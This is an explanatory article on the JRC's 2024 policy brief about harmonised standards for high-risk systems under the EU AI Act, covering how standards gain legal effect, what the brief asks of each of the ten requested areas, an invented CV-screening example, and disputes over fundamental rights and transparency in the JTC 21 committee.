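# The JRC brief "Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act": what it asks of the standards, how it was received, and why they are late

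## What the brief is and how standards work under the AI Act

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* is a policy brief of about seven pages on the technical standards that spell out how companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published it on 24 October 2024, nearly three months after the Act entered into force. Four of its seven authors, Josep Soler Garrido, Sarah de Nigris, Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sánchez, worked at the JRC. The other three were Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Thierry Boulangé.

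Experts were already drafting the standards when the Act's final text appeared, and the brief was meant to help them bring the drafts into line with it. It describes six characteristics that the standards should have and comments on each of the ten areas in which the Commission had asked for standards. According to a disclaimer at the end, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Commission's official position, so the brief is not binding. Drafters still had good reason to read it closely, because the Commission decides which standards gain legal effect and the JRC helps it to judge them.

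The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems and leaves most alone. Its most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The brief deals only with these systems. In 2024 the rules for them were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

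### Essential requirements and technical detail

Since 1985, EU product legislation has followed the "New Approach". It states only "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The European Commission explained this in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The AI Act follows the same model, with one large addition. In *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, slides he presented as a Commission official, André summed up the proposal as product safety legislation plus a layer of fundamental rights.

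The Act requires "effective" human oversight and data with "appropriate" statistical properties, but it does not say how much oversight is effective or which properties count. A provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, has to work that out from the risks of its own product. Standards can leave less for the provider to work out, for example by setting out which statistical properties of a dataset are worth measuring, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained.

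The order for standards covers ten areas. They are the same in the original request of May 2023 and in its replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which matches each area to a provision of the final Act:

| Requested area | Provision of the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management systems | Article 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 |
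| Record keeping through logging | Article 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |
| Quality management systems, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

Articles 9 to 15 concern the AI system. Article 17 concerns the documented policies and procedures by which the provider keeps its systems compliant. Under Article 43, a system must pass a check by either the provider or an outside body before it goes on the market. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own, and the Commission told the drafters to cover it in the other standards, above all the one on quality management.

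In the request, "accuracy" means a system's ability to do the task its makers designed it for. Statistical accuracy, the share of correct outputs, is only one way to measure that.

The Act has a separate chapter of obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the request does not cover those obligations. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for these models, although Article 40 of the Act would also allow standards for them. However, the brief states that the requested standards should apply to every high-risk system, including those with a general-purpose model as a component. A recruitment tool that runs on a language model can be such a system, so the drafters cannot write only for older and simpler kinds of machine learning.

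### From request to citation

The procedure starts with the standardisation request, a formal decision under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. Organisations that receive a request may refuse it, but CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, accepted this one.

Under the 2025 request, each harmonised standard must include an annex, known as Annex Z, that links its clauses to the provisions of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. Where applicable, the standard must also include testing procedures and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively.

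Experts in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, then write the text by consensus, which in standards work means that no important party maintains a serious objection, not that everyone agrees. The finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then hold a formal vote, followed by ratification.

At that point the standard exists, but following it has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission must first assess whether the text satisfies the requirements it aims to cover and complies with the request. For AI, the Commission's own staff do this using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources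 of the company, which is hard to reconcile with a standard on quality management. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. Following the standard has legal effect from this publication, which is known as citation.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete the whole process, through to citation. Two catalogue entries, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*, give 30 October 2025 as the date the draft went to public enquiry and 11 June 2026 as the date the formal vote closed. CEN-CENELEC announced the approval in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expected citation later that year. Citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. In the four months between the vote and citation, a company would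 have gained no legal advantage from following the standard fully, even though it was approved.

Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the presumption of conformity does

If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Following a standard on logging, for example, creates no presumption about human oversight. In practice, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, according to the European Commission's guidance for companies. Authorities can still show that a system does not conform, because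 the legal duty comes from the Act and the standard is only a recognised way of meeting it.

Standards are voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance by other means. But some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product without an outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. If such a product contains a high-risk AI system, Article 43 of the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, allows this option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise, the manufacturer may need an outside assessor.

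Article 40 also leaves unclear whether standards on quality management can give a presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, it ties the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which ends at Article 15, but the quality management requirements are in Article 17, in Section 3. The Commission has nevertheless treated Article 17 as open to the presumption. The Digital Omnibus supports this reading. It orders further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and sectoral product laws together, and in that context refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections.

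At the time of the brief, JTC 21 had listed 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act. Much of what the committee produces carries no presumption of conformity, because documents that contain only guidance or recommendations cannot provide it. For example, the technical report described in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* explains how the standards fit together but sets no requirements.

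### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Experts join by applying to their national standards body. Four organisations that receive EU funding to represent weaker interests also follow the work: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. ECOS mostly observes, according to the Commission. Civil society groups such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part.

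Outsiders cannot easily establish how far industry dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate it. The Commission answered with a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence, and a headcount would not show who does the drafting. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

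The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 and does not draft standards. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were observers on the committee, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. These observers attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts. The JRC has also followed the work, as an institutional stakeholder. It does not draft the standards either, but influences them by assessing them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the JRC and the Commission's digital department reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act, and the Commission intends to draw on the JRC's expertise in its final reviews. The JRC can therefore advise the Commission on whether a standard meets the expectations set out in the brief.

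### The Commission's fallback

If the standards fail to arrive or prove inadequate, the Commission can write rules itself. Article 41 of the Act calls these common specifications, and they carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The conditions are strict. As the European Commission's *Article 41* sets them out, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must then have gone wrong:

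- no European standards organisation accepted the request
- the standards missed their deadline
- they do not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- they do not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements in question, with none expected within a reasonable period. Once the Commission cites such a standard, it must repeal the specifications that cover the same requirements. The recital published with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* describes these specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution".

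Common specifications would also be more demanding for providers than harmonised standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Article 40 contains no such duty for a provider that does not use a harmonised standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use its power to adopt common specifications and preferred to fill gaps with guidance while the standards were being drafted. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

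### The 2023 analysis

The brief was the JRC's second look at the subject. The first, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), came out on 17 May 2023, five days before the Commission issued its first request. It compared the standards that JTC 21 was then considering with the requirements of the draft Act. Soler Garrido, Evas and André, three of its eight authors, went on to write the brief. Many of the standards under consideration came from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and adopting existing texts would have saved years of work.

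The analysis found that these international standards covered the Act's requirements only in part, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. A more serious problem, which the brief draws from the same analysis, is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom AI systems affect. Adding clauses cannot easily fix this, because the difference changes what counts as a risk. For much the same reason, the Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a basis for meeting Article 17.

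JTC 21 had begun to move in this direction before the brief came out. ETUC (2024) reported in its September newsletter that the committee had declined, because of the specific European context, to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness. The committee had also opened its own European projects on quality management and conformity assessment.

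## What the brief says the standards should be like

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido et al.) describes six characteristics the standards should have, drawn from the final text of the Act and the standardisation request. They should serve the Act's aims, focus on AI systems and products, set clear and specific requirements, work for many sectors and types of system, keep up with current AI, and fit together as a set. The first characteristic explains why JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing ISO and IEC texts.

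### Organisational risk and risk to individuals

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. If the system wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank loses a little interest income, while the applicant may lose a home. The bank may accept many such refusals if the system also reduces defaults. If the wrong refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group, they may also be unlawful discrimination. A bank that assesses risks to its own objectives could record this as a risk of fines or bad press and weigh it against profit. If it assessed risks to applicants instead, it could list the same problem but judge differently how serious it is and how much the bank must do about it.

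The brief describes these two kinds of risk management as fundamentally different and calls for the standards to focus on the second. The European Commission took the same position in its 2025 request. It defined risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and stated that harmonised standards should not be based on ISO or IEC texts unless those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose, approach and definitions.

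*An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) described ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a strong candidate for adoption under the Act because it fitted an existing framework for certifying organisations. But the AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The brief said in October 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 differed from the Act in objectives and approach, but that a new European standard could still refer to some of the ISO/IEC standard's clauses.

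The European Commission gave the Ombudsman two reasons for eventually ruling ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. The standard's concept of "risk" is fundamentally different from the Act's, and their management systems have different overall objectives. The opening words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* show the second difference, because they require a system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". A management system that serves a company's own goals can work well without ensuring that compliance. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 may be able to reuse some of their work, but the standard gives them no presumption of conformity.

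### The other five characteristics

The brief recommends adding a product-centred view to the organisational view in international standards, because a company can have careful AI policies and still sell a harmful system. The techniques and processes in a standard should address the risks of the product itself, from its conception, when a provider can already identify some risks, until after its sale, when the provider monitors and updates it.

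The standards should also be precise. They should state the criteria and priorities that providers must observe when they build a system and when they or others assess it, so that an assessor can verify the result. The brief says that an excessive number of requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they are abstract or open. A provider faced with a long list of vague duties has to do a lot of work and still can't tell when it has done enough. Small companies have the most to gain from clear requirements, which reduce the effort and uncertainty of compliance.

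As far as possible, the requirements should be horizontal, meaning they apply to many types of AI system across sectors. This follows from the Act, which sets common requirements for high-risk systems in very different fields. Where necessary, standards can add requirements for one sector or one type of system, such as computer vision. They should also include guidance on how providers can apply the general requirements to their own products.

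The fifth characteristic, alignment with the state of the art, responds to the speed of AI development. Existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI, and the brief asks drafters to take current techniques and architectures fully into account. The request uses "state of the art" more cautiously, to mean methods that the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Drafters therefore have to cover very new systems using established methods, of which there may be few. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) calls evaluation practices immature and points out that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching over robust generalisation.

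Finally, the standards should work as a set, because the requirements interact. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data creates both a data quality problem and a security problem for the provider. The brief envisages a small number of core standards that refer to other documents for detail. However, the European Commission's general guidance on citation, *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), treats it as a defect if a standard refers to so many others that small companies cannot realistically obtain and apply them all.

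### What each standard should contain

The brief then goes through the ten requested areas, starting with risk management, on which much of the rest depends. The standard should specify how a provider identifies and reduces risks to people. Drafters can model it on standards for other regulated products, but they have to add elements specific to AI, such as the software lifecycle and the treatment of fundamental rights. The provider should have documents showing that it has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, and test results showing that its countermeasures work. Article 9 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, already requires tests against metrics and thresholds the provider has defined beforehand.

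The brief says the data standard should link data measures to identified risks. It should cover unwanted bias and set out techniques for measuring whether data are representative, correct and complete. It should also cover the origin of data, since flaws in data often cause unexpected harm once a system is running. The standard should require providers to explain why their quality metrics and governance processes suit the system, and to show that they are effective.

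Three standards concern what people need in order to supervise a system in use:

- **Record keeping.** The standard should define a minimum set of information to log, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions, along with items specific to machine learning. The provider should have a logging plan that it has documented and tested.
- **Transparency.** Deployers, the organisations that use a system, need to know its capabilities, limitations and performance, the circumstances that could create risks, and how to interpret its outputs. The evidence here is the information itself, which its intended audience must be able to understand. The brief is more positive about international work in this area: a planned ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation if it covers risks to individuals and society.
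- **Human oversight.** Measures range from technical explanations of a system's decisions to better interfaces and staff training. The provider should test whether its chosen measures actually prevent or reduce risks, with human participants where necessary. This is a demanding test, since a stop button is of little use if the operator trusts the system too much to press it.

Another three concern performance. The accuracy standard should help providers choose suitable metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy reliably and report the results. The robustness standard should cover how well a system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies in its environment, and require test protocols that state the exact conditions of each test. For cybersecurity, existing standards such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family can protect the IT infrastructure, but they do not fully cover attacks specific to AI, such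 as data poisoning (tampering with training data) or model evasion (designing inputs that cause mistakes). The provider should set security objectives and verify through tests that it has met them. These objectives should mainly apply to the system as a whole, because defences for a single model or dataset may be imperfect.

The last two areas are quality management and conformity assessment. The quality management standard should describe how a provider organises its planning, resources, design, development and risk management, and how it monitors the system after sale. The provider's written policies and procedures are the main evidence. The conformity assessment standard should explain how to check a system before sale and how to judge the competence of the people who check it, whether they work for the provider or an outside body. It can be fairly short because the other standards define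 what to check.

### Precision without fixed thresholds

The authors want precise standards, but in six of the ten areas they accept that a standard cannot, or need not, prescribe the same solution for every system:

| Area | What the standard leaves open | What it should specify instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Specific measures against each risk | Processes, outcomes and criteria for testing the measures |
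| Record keeping | The full list of events to log | A minimum set and criteria for adding to it |
| Human oversight | The full list of oversight measures | How to select, implement and test them |
| Accuracy | Metrics, thresholds and full details of measurement | Criteria for choosing and justifying metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | A full list of techniques and a universal way to measure robustness | Criteria for selecting measures, and conditions for testing |
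| Cybersecurity | Concrete security measures | A risk assessment and mitigation plan, with objectives to verify |

This is hard to avoid because how much error people can tolerate depends on the use. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a speech recognition system that makes mistakes with some accents. The acceptable level of risk may be quite different when the system helps dispatch ambulances than when it helps assess primary school pupils. A single threshold would probably be too lax for dispatching ambulances or needlessly strict for assessing pupils.

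The brief proposes standardising how the provider makes the decision. The provider still chooses the metric, threshold or safeguard, but the standard specifies what to consider, what reasons and evidence to record, and how to test the result. This gives an assessor much more to check than a general principle would. A provider could still follow every step and choose a lenient threshold, and critics object that such standards leave value judgements to companies.

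Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the test methods and that "profiles" for each sector set the thresholds. A profile for medical triage, for example, could specify the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect. The request leaves room for this because it allows specifications for particular sectors and, where justified, asks for accuracy metrics specific to certain systems. Sector profiles would probably do more to limit lenient choices than better wording in the general standards, but experts would have to write them one sector at a time.

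### An invented example: screening CVs

Suppose a provider tests a CV-screening tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool shortlists 240 of the men (24%) and 180 of the women (18%), so women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's.

Suppose the standard says only that "bias shall be appropriately addressed". The provider might say that it removed names and gender from the CVs. An assessor could confirm this, but the clause gives no basis for deciding whether it is enough. One assessor might accept the measure and another might reject the tool because of the 0.75 ratio, and neither would be misreading the clause. The provider might not have calculated the ratio, since the clause doesn't require it.

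A clause closer to what the brief recommends might read as follows (this wording is also invented):

> Before testing, the provider shall identify the groups that the system could disadvantage, choose a metric that compares outcomes between them, and set a minimum acceptable result. The provider shall justify each choice in terms of the identified risks. It shall test the system on data representative of the applicants its intended users receive, and report the statistical uncertainty. If the result falls below the minimum, the provider shall reduce the disparity and repeat the test.

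Now the assessor can check that the provider set its minimum before the test, that its reasons refer to the risks it identified, and that the test data resemble real applicants. The assessor can also recalculate the ratio. If the provider set a minimum of 0.8, the tool fails, and the provider must improve and retest it.

But the same tool would have passed if the provider had set the minimum at 0.7. The choice of metric matters just as much. Suppose recruiters had judged 400 of the men and 300 of the women qualified, and the tool had shortlisted only people from those groups. It would then have selected 60% of the qualified applicants of each sex, so a provider that compared only qualified applicants would report no disparity. This metric is reasonable, but it relies on the recruiters' judgements, which may be biased.

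With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.75 ratio runs from about 0.63 to 0.89. The clause also does not specify whether the estimate alone must reach the minimum or the whole interval must lie above it. Drafters could fix this omission in a sentence. Choosing the metric and the minimum is harder, because they must decide what counts as fair treatment in hiring and how much disparity to accept.

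### How the Commission checks a standard

Much of the Commission's assessment checklist, the *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, matches the brief. Terminology must be consistent with EU law, which would be a problem for a standard that adopted an organisational concept of risk. Tests must show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and the brief similarly asks for verifiable requirements. Chains of references to other standards must be limited and coherent. However, nothing in the checklist requires a standard to apply across sectors.

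Requiring reproducible tests for AI needs some care, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. The invented CV tool might shortlist slightly different people each time it runs. Bisconti and Galisai propose to define reproducibility as measured properties staying stable under controlled variation. Under that definition, the shortlist could change between runs as long as the ratio of women's to men's selection rates stayed within stated limits.

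The checklist is stricter than the brief about choices. It rules out "arbitrary choices" and allows conditional ones only if there is a "clear, objective and reproducible criterion for each choice". The brief's approach depends on providers making choices, so it can meet this test only if drafters write very precise selection criteria. The invented clause would probably fail, because it requires reasons for the minimum but gives no objective criterion for preferring 0.8 to 0.7. The European Commission's 2016 guidance lists two similar faults: claiming to cover a legal requirement while providing only an assessment method, without the result to be achieved, and offering a choice the law does not allow. Drafters could reply that the Act itself lets providers define metrics and thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose. That is a good answer to the objection about choice, but the standard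 would still not specify the result to be achieved.

The checklist's rule against requirements on a company's competence or resources fits the brief's emphasis on products. The rule appears to conflict with a quality management standard, but the 2016 guidance largely resolves this, because it rules out management system requirements only where the Commission has not requested them, and for AI it has. The assessor competence criteria that the brief recommends could also conflict with the rule. But the request allows CEN and CENELEC to cover conformity assessment in a document other than a harmonised standard, and that document would not need to pass the assessment for citation.

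## Where others disagree about what standards can do

Law firms, professional bodies and trade writers mostly summarised the brief. In December 2024, two months after it came out, Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the whole arrangement, sent the Commission a list of questions. One cited "JRC reports" on the gaps between international standards and the Act. The group did not name them, but the brief and the 2023 analysis both describe such gaps. The group asked whether JTC 21's reliance on ISO texts worried the Commission, given that small firms, academics and civil society have less of a voice at ISO.

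In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials agreed that ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk made it unsuitable for the Act. But they said other international standards might still be suitable, partly because many European experts had helped write them.

Reusing international texts is normal in European standardisation. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that ISO and IEC standards take precedence where they exist, unless someone can show that they do not meet the Commission's request. They report that almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. The brief therefore advised drafters to depart from a well-established practice, and the Commission and one of its sharpest critics largely agreed with that advice.

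They agree much less about whether standards can serve their purpose at all. Much of that argument predates the brief, but it directly concerns the brief's assumption that a well-written standard can help protect people's rights.

### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

Harmonised standards developed around product safety. Gornet and Maxwell point out that the EU's general law on standards lists health, safety and the environment among the things a technical specification can cover, but not fundamental rights. A 2019 regulation allows authorities to stop products that seriously threaten "any other public interest", which could include fundamental rights, though the text does not mention them explicitly. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label for products that comply with EU rules, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

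Gornet and Maxwell, of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, argue that this cannot succeed because whether someone has violated a right depends too much on context, and a court has to decide it. They still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

Whether it is lawful to use the invented CV-screening tool from the previous section depends on the setting, much more than a toy's flammability does. The tool shortlisted women at 0.75 times the rate of men. Under EU law, a neutral-looking selection method that puts women at a disadvantage can still be lawful if the employer can justify it objectively. That depends on the job and on what other methods the employer could have used, and the provider may know neither when it tests the tool.

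People who have taken part in standard-setting raise similar doubts in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report that draws on interviews with more than ten of them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that a company could take every prescribed step to detect and correct bias, comply with the law and still cause harm. The report also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, on the Act's ambiguous wording. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define an acceptable level. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that legislators and judges would normally settle such questions, but that the EU has handed them to standards bodies.

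Ho-Dac (2023), a law professor and volunteer member of the French standards commission on AI, disagrees in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that because the Act, still a proposal when she wrote, requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights, a standard that translates this duty into technical terms has to deal with rights too. She claims only that standards can do this "at least partly", and she does not think that legislators would be abandoning their responsibility. Standards could also teach engineers what rights mean for the systems they build. She accepts that critics have valid complaints about how the standards bodies work.

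These positions are closer than they first appear. Gornet and Maxwell accept standards as a source of good practice. Neither Ho-Dac's case nor the brief's depends on a standard settling whether a particular applicant suffered discrimination, and the brief calls only for tested measures against identified risks. The presumption of conformity also covers only the Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law. Gornet and Maxwell's objection is therefore a good reason for an employer who buys the CV tool to treat the CE mark as a sign that the provider made the required checks, but not as a finding that the tool treats women lawfully.

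The question of acceptable risk is harder to answer from the brief, because it leaves most thresholds to the provider. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than specific outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

The Commission replied to the group that many more fundamental rights experts were involved in these standards than in those for other product safety laws. Its request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather such expertise. These experts could improve a standard, for instance by pointing out groups that engineers had overlooked. But expertise in discrimination law does not give anyone the authority to decide how much disparity a society should tolerate. If the EU wants a common limit, its legislators have a better claim to set it than a technical committee does.

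### How demanding should the standards be?

The brief warns against too many requirements, especially vague ones. Corporate Europe Observatory worries more that the standards will require too little. It accuses large technology companies of pushing for light standards that authorities would struggle to enforce. Hallensleben gave this some support when he said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements, and that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones.

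Shrishak explained how a company can influence a standard without openly opposing anything. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

Fewer requirements are not necessarily better for business. A standard modelled on a multinational's procedures might cost the multinational almost nothing and a firm of ten people a great deal. Cutting clauses would not help the small firm much if the rest were still written for firms with a compliance department. The clear, checkable requirements that the brief favours would probably help it more.

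Gornet and Maxwell doubt that a small provider can realistically ignore a standard that is too demanding, even though it can in theory. Proving compliance by other means is harder, and they describe standards as almost obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. Small firms would usually find it hardest to prove compliance without a standard, so they have the most to lose from a badly written one.

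The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 review of the drafts had found problems mainly with the "granularity" of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It did not say whether the requirements were too detailed or not detailed enough. The brief had asked for precise requirements and a coherent set of standards only four months before the review, so the drafters had little time to act on it.

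### Two court rulings

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has twice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so a badly written standard matters more than it would if it were only advice.

The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began as an Irish dispute over building materials. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private organisations write them. EU courts can therefore rule on what a standard means. The Court also stressed the Commission's responsibility for the result. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which quotes the judgment's requirement that the Commission subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts.

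In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled against them in 2021, but they won on appeal to the Court of Justice in March 2024. The Court of Justice held that people must have free access to the law, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

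Both rulings concern finished standards. They don't settle how much the public may know about the drafting, when most of the important choices are made.

### The complaint and the Commission's reply

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles should apply to the drafting. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management and quality management. In July it complained to the Ombudsman. In August the Commission's digital department replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

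The complaint called for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups:

- the Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards
- consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- the public should have access to minutes and working documents
- the Commission should do more to balance the interests represented

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. This was a clearer acknowledgement than it had given the group a year earlier, when it said it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. It still maintained that it had no power to interfere in technical content, as long as the standards follow EU law and meet the Act's requirements.

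On access, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. It said that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, so the 2024 ruling does not cover them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The argument is plausible, but the Court has not endorsed it. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the judges had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. The Commission's reasoning also implies that it should have to disclose EN 18286, the quality management standard, on request, because the standard was cited in October 2026.

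The Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that develop AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but a weak one for keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer could stay on the committee while the public learned who employed her. The Commission's only response on publishing the committee's composition or documents was that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

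The two sides also described the confidentiality rules differently. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. The Commission's longer quotation shows that this rule applies only when participants use information that is not in the official minutes, and that they can reveal names with prior consent. The difference is small for outsiders because the minutes are not public either.

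### Two counts of one committee

Without a public list of affiliations, Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21. It found 143:

| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and added that technical standards need industry's input. But a year later it cited the March 2025 questionnaire, in which experts from outside industry, including independents, made up more than half.

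The committee is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so the two counts probably measured different things. Corporate Europe Observatory counted people who advertise their work on the committee. The Commission said that the full list had more than 200 names, so the search found at most about 70% of them. If company employees are more likely than civil servants to mention standards work on LinkedIn, the search would overstate industry's share. The questionnaire may have understated it, because the committee's task group on inclusiveness ran it and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The Commission gave no response rate.

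Consultants could explain much of the remaining difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because companies may be paying them, but some might call themselves independent in a questionnaire. If the group had counted all 24 consultants outside industry, its sample would be 38% industry and 62% everyone else, which is compatible with the Commission's "more than half". The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified them. Making consultants name their clients, as the complaint proposed, would be a better way to find out whom they represent than another survey.

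Neither count supports the stronger claim that a few large technology companies dominate by numbers. More than half of the company representatives in the search worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, roughly as many people as civil society had. The search found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

The better evidence for dominance comes from the interviews. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each and send experts through all of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee's work for the consumer organisation BEUC, had seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments when they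 worked for the same company. These anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they describe a kind of influence that a headcount would not reveal, especially in working groups that decide by consensus.

On average, the EU gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, which represents workers. These sums have to cover all their standards work, of which AI is only one part. The Commission told the Ombudsman that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but acknowledged that long procedures and the cost of taking part still cause them difficulty. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, and a faster procedure could make it harder for these organisations to keep up.

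### The Ombudsman's decision

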